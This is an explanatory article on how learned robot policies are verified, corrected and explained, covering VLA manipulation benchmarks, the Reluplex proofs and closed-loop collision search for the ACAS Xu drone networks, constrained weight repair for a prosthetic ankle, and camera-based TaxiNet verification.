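# Why learned robots are hard to verify and to correct, and what explanation adds

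## What it means to verify, correct and explain a learned robot

A learned robot is one whose behaviour, or an important part of it, comes from fitting a mathematical function to data instead of from rules that an engineer wrote. Some robot arms, drones and self-driving cars work this way. They cope with objects and places for which nobody had managed to write adequate rules, but nobody can point to the rule behind a given action. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to prove things about such robots, attributes both the ability and the difficulty to the growing complexity of their neural networks.

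Whoever releases a robot has to show beforehand that it will behave correctly, correct its errors when they appear, and explain what it did. With a conventional machine, engineers start each of these jobs from the program, which they can analyse, edit and quote. A learned robot also runs on software, but the part that chooses the next action is a long list of numbers fitted during training, so engineers need other methods.

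### The bowl and the plate

A robot arm at a table with a bowl, a plate and a few other objects is told to "put the bowl on the plate". Many robotics groups use this task, which comes from *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a set of 130 simulated household tasks for research on robots that learn one task after another. *LIBERO* defines each task by a distribution of starting states (which objects stand where, and in what condition) and a goal predicate, a true-or-false test on the state of the simulator. For this task, the predicate is On(bowl, plate).

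The policy is the function that turns what the robot senses, and any instruction, into its next action. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes it as $\pi: \mathcal{O} \times \mathcal{L} \to \Delta(\mathcal{A})$, which means that it takes an observation and an instruction and returns a probability distribution over actions. Here the observation is a pair of camera images plus the joint positions, and the action is a small movement of the hand. When the policy is one large network that acts on images and a written instruction, roboticists call it a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

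People steered the arm through each LIBERO task 50 times to produce the training data. The training procedure then adjusts the network's numerical weights so that the action it outputs at each recorded moment is as close as possible to the action the person took. Training uses only this comparison, not the goal predicate.

Once the arm moves by itself, each action changes what the camera shows next, so the robot and its surroundings form a closed loop. One complete run of the robot in this loop is called a rollout. If the hand is two centimetres off course, the camera shows an image that was not in any demonstration. The next action may then be worse, and errors can compound. Good scores on recorded images therefore do not guarantee that a rollout will succeed.

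Somebody also has to define the robot's operating domain, the set of places, conditions and tasks for which it is approved. For the arm, this could mean a particular table and set of objects, in daylight, with no children within reach. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes how engineers define the domain for farm machines by repeatedly comparing the written version with concrete scenarios, closing gaps and excluding edge cases that the machine cannot handle.

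Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training or test data and those the robot meets in use. It can happen well inside the operating domain, for example when a robot is approved for a plate anywhere on the table but the plate was in the same place in every demonstration. LIBERO comes close to this. Its standard tests largely keep layouts, cameras and starting poses fixed, and *Afford-VLA* (2026) warns that high scores there may not carry over to changed conditions. In example runs from *Boosting Vision-Language-Action Finetuning with Feasible Action Neighborhood Prior* (2026), moving the plate along one axis made a conventionally fine-tuned VLA fail to put the bowl on it, while the same VLA trained with a different method succeeded.

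### What an engineer can read

A hand-written controller might estimate the bowl's position, move the hand above it, close the gripper, lift by ten centimetres, travel to the plate's estimated position and open the gripper. An engineer can read each step, see which measurement it depends on, change ten centimetres to fifteen and predict the result. Large hand-written programs are hard to read too, but they have named parts with stated purposes. Manganaris and colleagues describe a long record of proofs about hand-written controllers.

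An engineer can inspect the learned policy's demonstrations, training objective, network layout and weights, as well as its output for any image. But no line of code means "go to the plate". A single weight, say 0.37, multiplies the output of an earlier unit, which depends on thousands of other weights and on the current image. The same weight is used in lifting the bowl and in opening a drawer, and its value has no meaning that an engineer could look up.

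A second obstacle, which would remain even if weights were easy to read, is that the demonstrations fit more than one rule. If the plate never moves, "move to the plate" and "move to the spot where the plate always stood" give identical actions, so training does not favor the rule that people had in mind.

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated two such rules by swapping the positions of the target object and another object while keeping the instruction the same. Five of the six VLAs tested closed the gripper almost exclusively at the target's old location, where the wrong object now stood. The sixth, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence, reached the moved target in 42 of 200 runs.

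### Verification, validation and ordinary testing

A specification is a statement of required behaviour precise enough to decide whether a given run satisfies it. On(bowl, plate) is a very small one. Temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", can express requirements on the whole run. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, write the demand for a steady grip as

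$$\Box(\text{ObjGrasped} \to (\text{StableGrasp}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{ObjReleased}))$$

or in words: whenever the hand has grasped an object, the grasp stays stable until release.

Verification means showing, by proof or by evidence with a stated error bound, that a system meets its specification. The strongest version, as Manganaris and colleagues frame it, is a proof that every run of the policy in its surroundings, from any starting state in a given set, satisfies the specification. Such proofs usually need an accurate model of the surroundings, and they scale badly. Two weaker methods require less. Falsification searches for a run that violates the specification, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Run-time monitoring checks for violations while the robot works.

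Ordinary testing is simpler still, since testers just run the robot and count its successes. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) reports 84% success for one policy on "put the bowl on the plate". This figure describes the starting states that the testers drew. It becomes verification evidence once they also state how they drew those states and give a confidence interval, which shows how far the true rate might be from the measured one. In practice, testing is much more common than automated analysis. Of 37 respondents in the small survey behind *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), 30% had checked their models by testing and 10% by automated analysis.

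Validation means checking whether the specification is what people wanted. Suppose the arm takes a bowl that has just held raw chicken, drags it across the table, knocks over a glass and drops the bowl onto the plate, where it comes to rest. This run meets the specification because On(bowl, plate) is true. A proof that every run ends with the bowl on the plate would complete the verification, but the owner of the kitchen would still reject the robot.

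Milder versions appear in benchmarks. *PermVLA* (2026) let policies keep acting after they first succeeded at placing a pot on a stove. One policy left the pot on its side, and the official success check still counted the goal as met. Peng and colleagues wrote safety requirements separate from the task goal and found that 6–21% of successful runs broke them. Huang and colleagues based their rules on US guidance for workplace safety and food hygiene. In plating and serving tasks, they found more violations per safety-relevant event among successful runs (about 0.10) than among all runs (about 0.06), so some policies seem to reach the goal through unsafe contact.

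*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) sorts defects in success checks into missing conditions, added conditions, indirect signals (such as treating a gripper command as proof of a grasp), loose geometry, and conditions that hold only for a moment while an object falls. Checks can also miss real successes. *Mixture of Horizons in Action Chunking* (2025) records a run in which the arm completed a bowl-on-plate task but the simulator did not register the success. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites an analysis of 413 runs of one robot-controlling agent that were marked as failures. The analysis attributed nearly a quarter of them to faulty checks: 79 to a success criterion that the instruction never mentioned and 19 to a predicate that contradicted the instruction.

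*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, points out that benchmarks publish a policy's success rate far more often than the error rate of the check used to measure that success. A stricter specification helps, but someone has to validate it too, and no proof can decide whether a tipped pot matters.

### From a failed run to a correction

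If the bowl slides off the plate in one run, that run is a failure, and the error is whatever makes such failures recur. A single run rarely identifies the error. *SPECOLA* (2026) gives an example from a bowl-stacking task in which the policy π0.5 failed on 6 of 25 layouts, and the benchmark gave all six failures the same partial score. Separate measurements of tilt, distance and arm position distinguished them. In one run the bowls stood correctly but the arms did not return to their starting pose, in another the arms returned but the bowls had tipped over, and the remaining four had both faults. Some failures are not caused by the policy at all. *Mixture of Horizons in Action Chunking* describes a simulator bug that makes the bowl stick to a small dish, after which no policy could succeed.

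A correction is any change meant to stop an error recurring. Five sorts come up again and again.

| Correction | What it changes | With the bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Override | A single action, during the run | A person takes the controls, or a safety filter stops the arm short of a glass |
| Code patch | Hand-written software around the network | The gripper may open only close to the plate |
| Retraining | The weights, through further data | New demonstrations with the plate in many places |
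| Weight change | Selected weights, by direct editing | An engineer weakens whatever ties "plate" to one spot |
| Narrower operating domain | The conditions of use | The plate must stand on a marked square |

A safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces any that would leave a defined safe region. Like any override, it leaves the error in the policy and depends on noticing trouble in time. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) adds a failure predictor and a backtracking controller without changing the policy's weights. According to a study cited in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, with more than about 2–3% false alarms, even a detector that caught every failure instantly would lose more to needless resets than it saved, and a real monitor with 7.25% did worse than no monitor at all.

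Retraining is meant to correct the error itself, but there is no guarantee of how much of it will disappear. Peng and colleagues retrained VLAs on demonstrations that satisfied their safety rules. The share of runs that were both successful and safe rose from near zero to between 7.5% and 29.8%, depending on the policy. The arm still broke a rule in 21–42% of the runs in which it engaged with the objects, and more demonstrations of the same kind did not eliminate these violations.

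Any change to the weights can also cause a regression, meaning a new error or the return of an old one. The risk is larger for a policy that keeps learning in use. Test results for a policy frozen at release remain valid as long as its surroundings resemble those of the test, whereas each update to a learning policy produces a different function from the one tested. Liu and colleagues trained policies on ten tasks in sequence. On their object-handling tasks, one network's success rate on earlier tasks fell by an average of 43 percentage points as it learned later ones, even with a method that replays stored examples of old tasks. Another method reduced the drop to 17 points, though methods that protect old skills generally learned new ones less well than plain continued training.

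What a robot learns from its owner also depends on what the owner believes about learning. Beierling, Richter and colleagues (2023) note in *What you need to know about a learning robot* that people who demonstrate a movement to a robot with eyes tend to add motions to help it follow. The robot may then learn these motions as part of the task.

### Three things called explanation

A causal account of an incident traces what led to the outcome and backs the story with a comparison: the plate stood left of its usual place, the arm went to the usual place, and with the plate moved back the arm succeeds. The comparison requires an intervention, a deliberate change to one input or internal value to see what follows. (Roboticists also use the word for a person taking over from the robot.)

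People also use "explanation" to mean an interpretation of the numbers a policy computes on its way to an action. Attention is one example. A VLA cuts its images and its instruction into small units called tokens, and attention sets how strongly one token draws on another. Zhang and colleagues found that when an object was moved, π0.5's attention from the object's name followed it to the new position, where the attention was 6.4 times the average for the image. The arm still mostly went to the old position, though an engineer who saw only the attention would have expected it to go to the new one.

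To find out why, they blocked two routes through the network separately. Blocking the route from the instruction through the image tokens to the action reduced reaches to the moved object from 29 in 200 runs to none (by a stricter count than the one that gave the earlier 42). Blocking the direct route from the instruction to the action raised them to 64. The policy was using the object's true position all along, but a memorised location was overriding it. In the original scenes, where the object had not been moved, blocking the direct route left 199 of 200 reaches intact, so ordinary testing could not have exposed the conflict.

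This account also yielded a correction. π0.5 produces an action by starting from random noise and refining it step by step along a predicted direction $v$. Zhang and colleagues measured how much each route contributes to that direction, $v_g$ for the route through the image and $v_d$ for the direct one, and replaced $v$ with

$$\tilde{v} = v + a\,v_g - b\,v_d.$$

Task success with moved objects rose from 16.6% to 40.8% without any change to the weights, but most runs still failed.

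Finally, the robot may state reasons, such as "the plate is on the left, so I am moving left". Such a statement is easy to read, but it can be plausible even when a different computation produced the action. A faithful explanation describes the process that actually produced the action. Testing for that requires another intervention, such as altering the statement and checking whether the arm's movement changes to match.

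Three questions apply to each case from here on. What did people check, against which specification and under which conditions? What did the correction change, and did it fix the underlying error or only the latest failure? What did the explanation add that the checks and the correction could not have provided on their own?

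## Proving properties of a small network for aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. It uses the position, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, to work out whether the drone should turn and how sharply. Its developers described encounters as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action changes the probabilities of what happens next. They computed the best advice for every situation in advance and stored it in a table. The table takes up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft electronics. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian (2018) fitted neural networks to the table, which cut the storage by a factor of 1,000.

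These networks are among the easiest learned controllers to verify because they are tiny, a few numbers describe each encounter, and the lookup table provides a reference answer for comparison. Nobody has such a reference for a robot arm handling a bowl and a plate. Researchers have been proving and refuting properties of an early prototype of these networks since 2017.

### Inputs, outputs and two properties

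Seven quantities describe an encounter. Five are inputs to a network: the distance $\rho$ in feet, the angle $\theta$ from the drone's heading to the intruder, the intruder's heading $\psi$ relative to the drone's, and the two speeds $v_{\text{own}}$ and $v_{\text{int}}$ in feet per second. The other two, the previous advisory and the time $\tau$ until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which network runs. With five possible previous advisories and nine values of $\tau$, there are 45 networks.

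Each network outputs five scores, one per advisory: clear of conflict (COC), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has six layers of 50 units between its inputs and outputs, with about 13,000 weights and biases in total. Each unit takes a weighted sum $z$ of the previous layer's values and outputs $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, where ReLU stands for rectified linear unit.

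Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote down ten properties that these networks ought to have. The third, $\phi_3$, concerns an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the drone, and requires that the advice is not "clear of conflict":

$$1500\le\rho\le1800,\quad |\theta|\le0.06,\quad \psi\ge3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}}\ge980,\quad v_{\text{int}}\ge960$$
$$\Rightarrow\quad s_{\text{COC}}>\min(s_{\text{WL}},s_{\text{WR}},s_{\text{SL}},s_{\text{SR}})$$

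Angles are in radians, so $\psi$ near $\pi$ means that the intruder is flying the opposite way. The eighth property, $\phi_8$, applies to one network, for a previous advisory of "weak left" and a large vertical separation. The intruder is behind the drone on the right and flying in roughly the same direction. The network should either continue with "weak left" or give the all-clear:

$$0\le\rho\le60760,\quad -\pi\le\theta\le-0.75\pi,\quad |\psi|\le0.1,\quad 600\le v_{\text{own}},v_{\text{int}}\le1200$$
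$$\Rightarrow\quad \min(s_{\text{COC}},s_{\text{WL}})\le\min(s_{\text{WR}},s_{\text{SL}},s_{\text{SR}})$$

Both properties specify a box of inputs and a condition on the output of a single run of the network. Each box contains infinitely many inputs, so nobody can check either property by trying them all.

### How Reluplex searches for a counterexample

Reluplex, the algorithm that Katz and colleagues built, tries to break the property. If it can show that no input does so, the property holds. It goes like this:

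1. Negate the property. For $\phi_3$, look for an input inside the box for which COC has the lowest score.
2. Write the network as constraints. Every weighted sum is a linear equation. Every ReLU unit becomes two variables, $z$ before the function and $a$ after it, with the rule $a=\max(0,z)$.
3. Ignore the ReLU rules for the moment and use simplex, the standard algorithm for linear constraints, to find values that satisfy all the equations and bounds.
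4. Find a pair that breaks its ReLU rule and adjust one of the two values. This may push other variables out of bounds, in which case simplex has to bring them back.
5. If the same pair has needed five adjustments, split the problem in two. One branch assumes $z\ge0$ and therefore $a=z$. The other assumes $z\le0$ and therefore $a=0$. In both branches the troublesome rule is now linear.
6. Abandon a branch when its constraints contradict each other. Stop altogether if every constraint holds, because the input found is then a real counterexample.

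If every branch ends in contradiction, the box contains no counterexample.

Step 5 takes most of the computation because every split can double the number of branches. A network with $n$ ReLU units can require $2^n$ branches, which is about $10^{90}$ for 300 units. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, by showing how to build any instance of 3-SAT, a hard logic problem, out of ReLU units. A better algorithm can therefore help on many networks, but nobody expects one that is fast on all of them.

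A network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to show what splitting achieves. Let $x$ lie in $[-1,1]$ and let

$$y=\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x).$$

Suppose we want to prove that $y<1.5$. Interval arithmetic, the method that requires the least computation, computes a range for each unit separately. $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ each lie between 0 and 1, so $y$ is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method does not account for both units depending on the same $x$, which prevents them from both being large.

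Splitting on the sign of $x$ determines how both units behave. If $x\ge0$, the first unit outputs $x$ and the second outputs 0, so $y=x\le1$. If $x\le0$, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs $-x$, so $y=-x\le1$. A counterexample would need $y\ge1.5$, which neither case allows, so the proof is complete.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in ACAS Xu. Reluplex keeps tightening the bounds on every variable, and once the bounds show that some $z$ cannot be negative, that unit needs no split. Katz and colleagues often had to split only about 10% of the units before the bounds determined the rest. For $\phi_8$, the deepest chain of nested splits had 69 steps out of a possible 300.

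### What the search proved and refuted

The table gives the results that Katz and colleagues report. Times are totals over all networks for which the search finished.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\phi_1$: distant, much slower intruder; COC score stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved on 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| $\phi_2$: same situation; COC never has the worst score | 36 | Proved on 1, refuted on 35 | 23 hours |
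| $\phi_3$: intruder ahead and approaching; not COC | 42 | Proved | 7.8 hours |
| $\phi_4$: slower intruder ahead, flying the same way; not COC | 42 | Proved | 3.5 hours |
| $\phi_5$: near intruder approaching from the left; strong right | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| $\phi_6$: intruder sufficiently far away; COC | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| $\phi_7$: large vertical separation; no strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
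| $\phi_8$: as above | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |
| $\phi_9$: nearby intruder after "weak right"; strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| $\phi_{10}$: distant intruder; COC | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

The totals were 130 proofs, 36 refutations and 5 timeouts, a large step in 2017. Reluplex also answered eight much simpler questions about two of the networks, each within 93 seconds. Given four hours per question, two general-purpose logic solvers answered none of the eight, two others answered two each, and a commercial optimiser answered three.

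The two refuted properties led to different conclusions. For $\phi_8$, the counterexample was an input on which the network's output differed from the original table. Simulations had already suggested this discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network. For $\phi_2$, Katz and colleagues decided that the networks were fine and the property was wrong. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advice, so after a turn they may rate COC worst even when the intruder is far away. They discovered this failure of validation only after 35 counterexamples.

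Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness, which means that no change of up to $\delta$ in any input alters the advice. At one of their five test points, the proof for the same network took 6 seconds for $\delta=0.01$ and about four hours for $\delta=0.1$. The size of the input box can matter as much as the size of the network, so a report that a large network has been "verified" is hard to judge without knowing the size of the box.

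Rounding errors could also make Reluplex's proofs wrong, because it uses floating-point numbers; exact arithmetic was too slow. Reluplex measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds $10^{-6}$. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this raises confidence in the results but doesn't guarantee soundness.

### Why a correct answer can still end in a collision

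At the speeds $\phi_3$ covers, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. From 1,800 feet they meet in less than a second, and in that time a strong turn moves the drone about 20 feet sideways. The aircraft can therefore collide even if all 42 proofs are right and the network advises a turn as required.

The property concerns one output, but whether the drone avoids a collision depends on a long sequence of outputs and on how the aircraft responds to each, so a proof of safety has to include the closed loop. There are also many encounters that none of the ten boxes covers.

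Bak and Tran (2022) attempted such a proof in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, using assumptions that favour the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows each new advisory instantly and exactly. A near mid-air collision means the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. Every encounter starts with the intruder beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet.

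Their method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that the network receives only a finite number of inputs and a computer can run it on each one instead of analysing its inside. They then work backwards from the collision states, which they divide into 1,267,200 pieces. For each piece, they calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, keep only the earlier states in which the network issues the command that leads to the collision, and repeat the step. If a chain of states reaches back beyond 60,760 feet, it describes a complete flight from a legitimate start to a collision. If every chain ends before that distance, the rounded system is safe.

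The search found collisions in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the starting positions with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided.

In one encounter the drone is slow and the intruder fast. The network advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the turn comes too late. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this, although it would probably require retraining. A second encounter is more serious because the collision would not have happened without the system. The intruder is approaching from behind and the drone is already moving away from its path, but the network commands a turn that takes the drone back into that path.

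Earlier simulations had found that the networks improved safety, but they compared the number of near-collisions with and without the system over many random encounters. A system can do well on that comparison while causing a few collisions of its own. Random testing is also poor at finding rare cases. Bak and Tran simulated encounters in batches of 1.5 million. They found an average of 17 collisions per batch when the aircraft were at a single altitude, and 0.07 when the aircraft were also converging vertically. In 150 million simulations of the second kind, no colliding drone flew faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

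They then tried to correct the problem by narrowing the operating domain. Many of the collisions involved a slow drone, so they restricted its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and obtained a proof of safety in 32 minutes. This is a real closed-loop proof, but its use is limited. It holds for the system with rounding added, it checks for collisions only once per second, and the minimum speed it covers, about 1,100 kilometres per hour, is faster than an airliner cruises.

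One of the collisions also came with something close to an explanation. In a flight of 159 seconds, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, when the angle $\theta$ passed from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. Both values describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran call this jump a strong candidate for the root cause. Confirming it would require an intervention, such as retraining the network on an encoding of the angle without the jump and replaying the encounter. Even unconfirmed, the clue gives an engineer something to act on. The successful proofs provide no similar clue. The search for $\phi_1$ involved about 1.5 million splits, and a list of the abandoned branches gives no reason that a person could use.

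### Repairing weights under constraints

When a search finds a counterexample, the usual response is to retrain the network on counterexamples or on corrections from people. The retrained network may still fail even on the known counterexamples. Repair methods instead treat the requirement as a hard constraint and solve for weights that satisfy it.

*Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2023) does this for a powered lower-leg prosthesis. A network with three hidden layers of 32 ReLU units reads motion sensors on the upper and lower leg and outputs an ankle angle, which a conventional controller follows. The network learned from recordings of a healthy person walking. Majd and colleagues wanted to impose three kinds of limit: a range for the ankle angle, a maximum rate of change, and a combination of thigh and ankle angles to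 avoid, of the sort a doctor might consider harmful to a patient.

Their method changes the weights $W$ and biases $b$ of one layer, starting from the trained values $W_0$ and $b_0$, and leaves the others alone:

$$\min_{W,\,b,\,\delta}\ \sum_n \|y_n-t_n\|^2+\delta$$
$$\text{subject to}\quad \Psi(y_n,x_n)\ \text{for every sample to be repaired},\quad \|W-W_0\|_\infty\le\delta,\quad \|b-b_0\|_\infty\le\delta$$

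The sum keeps the outputs $y_n$ close to the training targets $t_n$. $\delta$ is an upper limit on the change to any single weight or bias, so minimising it discourages large edits. $\Psi$ is the safety requirement, which every solution must satisfy on the listed samples.

Unlike Reluplex, which searches for an input with the weights fixed, this method searches for weights with the inputs fixed. Each ReLU unit again has two linear cases, and the solver has to choose one for every unit on every sample, so the search again takes a lot of computation. The method changes only one layer because, if two layers changed at once, their unknown weights would multiply each other and the constraints would no longer be linear.

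The solution guarantees that every sample in the repair set, 150 of them in the main experiments, satisfies the requirement. It guarantees nothing for other inputs, and the behaviour may change on any of them because the edited layer takes part in every output. The sum restrains the outputs only at the data points. Keeping $\delta$ small gives limited protection because, as Majd and colleagues point out, subtle changes in weights can alter a network's performance considerably.

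So they measured the side effects on 2,000 other samples. The first figure in each cell below is the share of violating samples that the method repaired. The second is the share of test samples that were safe before the repair but violated the limit afterwards.

| Method | Angle range | Rate of change | Angles to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained repair | 99% / 0.09% | 98% / 0.19% | 93% / 0.11% |
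| Fine-tuning on hand-labelled violations | 97% / 0.95% | 88% / 2.47% | 72% / 0.27% |
| Retraining from scratch | 98% / 0.65% | 98% / 0.28% | 76% / 0.12% |
| REASSURE (local patches) | 97% / 0% | 19% / 85% | No solution |

Constrained repair performs best overall, but retraining does almost as well on the first two limits. Constrained repair has a clear advantage only on the third, which has an if-then form. REASSURE, a rival method, adds patches to the network that apply only in certain regions of the input space. It guarantees the requirement throughout each patched region, a stronger guarantee than constrained repair offers, but it broke 85% of the test samples in the rate experiment. Majd and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, on their own task.

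They also tested the range and rate limits on the prosthetic ankle. The same healthy person walked on it for ten minutes, attached through a carbon-fibre frame, and the outputs stayed within both limits even for sensor readings far from the repair set. This is encouraging, though the test was short and involved only one person.

A stronger guarantee requires a verifier as well as a solver. The solver repairs the network, the verifier searches the whole input region for further violations, and the solver adds these to its list and starts again. Majd and colleagues prove that if this process ends, the requirement holds throughout the region, but they do not prove that it will end. A workshop abstract by Majd, Clark and colleagues, *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics*, also describes repairing a policy and then verifying that it is locally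 safe.

Computing time limits all of this to small networks. The largest network repaired had 256 units per layer, and the solver was stopped after ten hours with the best solution it had found so far. In a network with 64 units per layer, repairing ten well-chosen units took 30 minutes instead of six hours and gave nearly as good a result. Even a perfect repair would only guarantee limits on each output of the network, as $\phi_3$ does for the drone, and would not show that the person wearing the leg will stay upright.

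### What verifiers can handle now

Reluplex has had many successors. Katz and others developed Marabou, a broader framework, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a version for convolutional networks, the kind most used for images. But the leading tools now rely mainly on better bounds, and split the problem into cases only when those bounds are inconclusive.

The earlier example shows why. Interval arithmetic gave $y\le2$ because it stored only two numbers per unit. Linear bound propagation stores linear functions of the input instead. On $[-1,1]$, the straight line $(x+1)/2$ never falls below $\text{ReLU}(x)$, and $(1-x)/2$ never falls below $\text{ReLU}(-x)$. Add the two lines, and $x$ cancels:

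$$y\le\frac{x+1}{2}+\frac{1-x}{2}=1$$

This proves $y<1.5$ without any split. In deep networks the gaps between lines and units accumulate, so the tools still have to split. But each branch now needs only a quick recalculation of bounds, which graphics processors do in large batches. The tool α,β-CROWN works this way. It won the field's annual competition in 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

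The competition is a fair guide to the state of the art, because the organisers run all tools on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the previous year's report, covers 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition still uses the ACAS Xu properties, as 186 combinations of network and property. Tools now have a limit of 116 seconds for each combination, though some originally took days to check.

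VGG16, an image classifier at the other end of the scale, has 138 million parameters. But its properties concern small changes to a given photograph, in some cases to a single pixel, while $\phi_7$ covers every position and heading in the system's range. The transformers in the competition, which belong to the same family of networks as VLAs, have two or three layers and three attention heads. Their designers shrank them to make verification feasible, and the networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The proposers of an object detector replaced the main part of its network with a much smaller one. In one set of problems, meant for indoor robots, the verifier must determine whether a classifier's answer stays the same when the camera moves a hundredth of a millimetre.

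The best tools still fail to decide some properties of mid-sized networks. One of the new problem sets uses seven-layer image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. With 1,000 seconds per property, α,β-CROWN failed to decide 5% of 60,000 properties overall, and 14% of those for the worst network.

The verifiers can also be wrong. In the competition, a tool gets 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. Two of the problem sets exist mainly to catch bugs, one with answers known in advance and the other with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Rounding still causes problems nine years after Reluplex. In earlier editions, one tool could prove a property while another claimed to refute it with an input that narrowly missed the conditions, and the rules could in principle count both as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample has to meet the original conditions exactly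 before it can overturn another tool's proof.

Some of the problems do include a closed loop. The cersyve problems combine the policy, the equations of motion and a safety certificate into one network. The certificate is a learned function that marks out a set of safe states, and the tools have to show that a system starting anywhere in this set never leaves it. This is much closer than $\phi_3$ to what Bak and Tran wanted. Each of the nine control tasks has between two and six state variables, and someone had to write down its equations of motion first.

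## Verifying an aircraft that steers by camera

TaxiNet is a neural network Boeing developed for an experimental system that steers aircraft along taxiways. It uses a picture from a camera on the aircraft to estimate the aircraft's distance $p$ from the centre line and the angle $\theta$ between its heading and that line. A conventional controller turns the estimates into a steering command, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture.

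If the taxiway extends 8 metres to each side of the centre line, the main requirement is a short formula, $\Box(|p|\le 8)$, which means that the aircraft always stays within 8 metres of the line. The proof for ACAS Xu had to cover inputs defined by a range of distances, angles and speeds. TaxiNet's input is a picture, so a proof about the network also needs a definition of the pictures it has to cover.

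### Which pictures count as a runway?

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studied a much smaller network for the same job. (This is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of Reluplex.) The network reads greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels, so it has 128 inputs. Verifying it directly would have required defining which combinations of pixel values look like a runway.

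A box in which each pixel can be anything from black to white contains all runway pictures, but nearly everything else in it is noise. The network may well give a dangerous command for some of that noise, and the proof would then fail for a reason that doesn't matter in flight. Dividing the box into smaller ones is also impractical. Dividing position and heading into 128 intervals each gives 16,384 cells, but dividing the brightness range of each of 128 pixels in half gives $2^{128}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$.

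*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to model the range of images a system might meet in the real world. Verifiers usually avoid this problem by starting from a given photograph and allowing a small change to each pixel. Katz and colleagues point out that this covers noise but misses skid marks and changes in lighting. A shadow across the runway changes many pixels by a lot, but the picture is still an ordinary one.

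### A generator in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a second network that generates the images. They trained it as a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones while a generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Their generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two extra numbers, called latents, which vary details such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. They used 10,000 flight-simulator images for training, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway.

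The generator's output has the same format as the controller's input, so the two can be joined into one network with four inputs. The steering angle follows from the estimates as $\phi=-0.74\,\hat p-0.44\,\hat\theta$. The original generator was unsuitable for verification tools, so Katz and colleagues trained a smaller one, with four layers of 256 ReLU units, to copy it. The proof then goes like this:

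1. Divide the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, find the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all latent values, using bound propagation and splitting.
3. Work out every cell that the aircraft could enter next, using the equations of motion with speed $v=5$ m/s, wheelbase $L=5$ m and time step $\Delta t$:
$$p'=p+v\,\Delta t\sin\theta,\qquad \theta'=\theta+\tfrac{v}{L}\,\Delta t\tan\phi$$
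4. Mark every cell that is off the runway. Then mark every cell that could lead to a marked one, and repeat until no new cells turn up.

The aircraft is safe if it starts in an unmarked cell. It may still be safe if it starts in a marked cell, because step 3 overestimates where the aircraft can go.

The proof covers every starting position on the runway, whose edges are 10 metres from the centre, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. The undecided cells are near an edge, with the aircraft pointing outwards. An aircraft 9.5 metres out and heading 10 degrees away from the centre line drifts 0.87 metres per second, so it has about 0.6 seconds to turn before it reaches the edge. A second calculation follows the cells forwards in time. From anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the set of possible states shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region around the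 centre, where the aircraft then stays. These are proofs about the closed loop, unlike the proof of $\phi_3$ for ACAS Xu.

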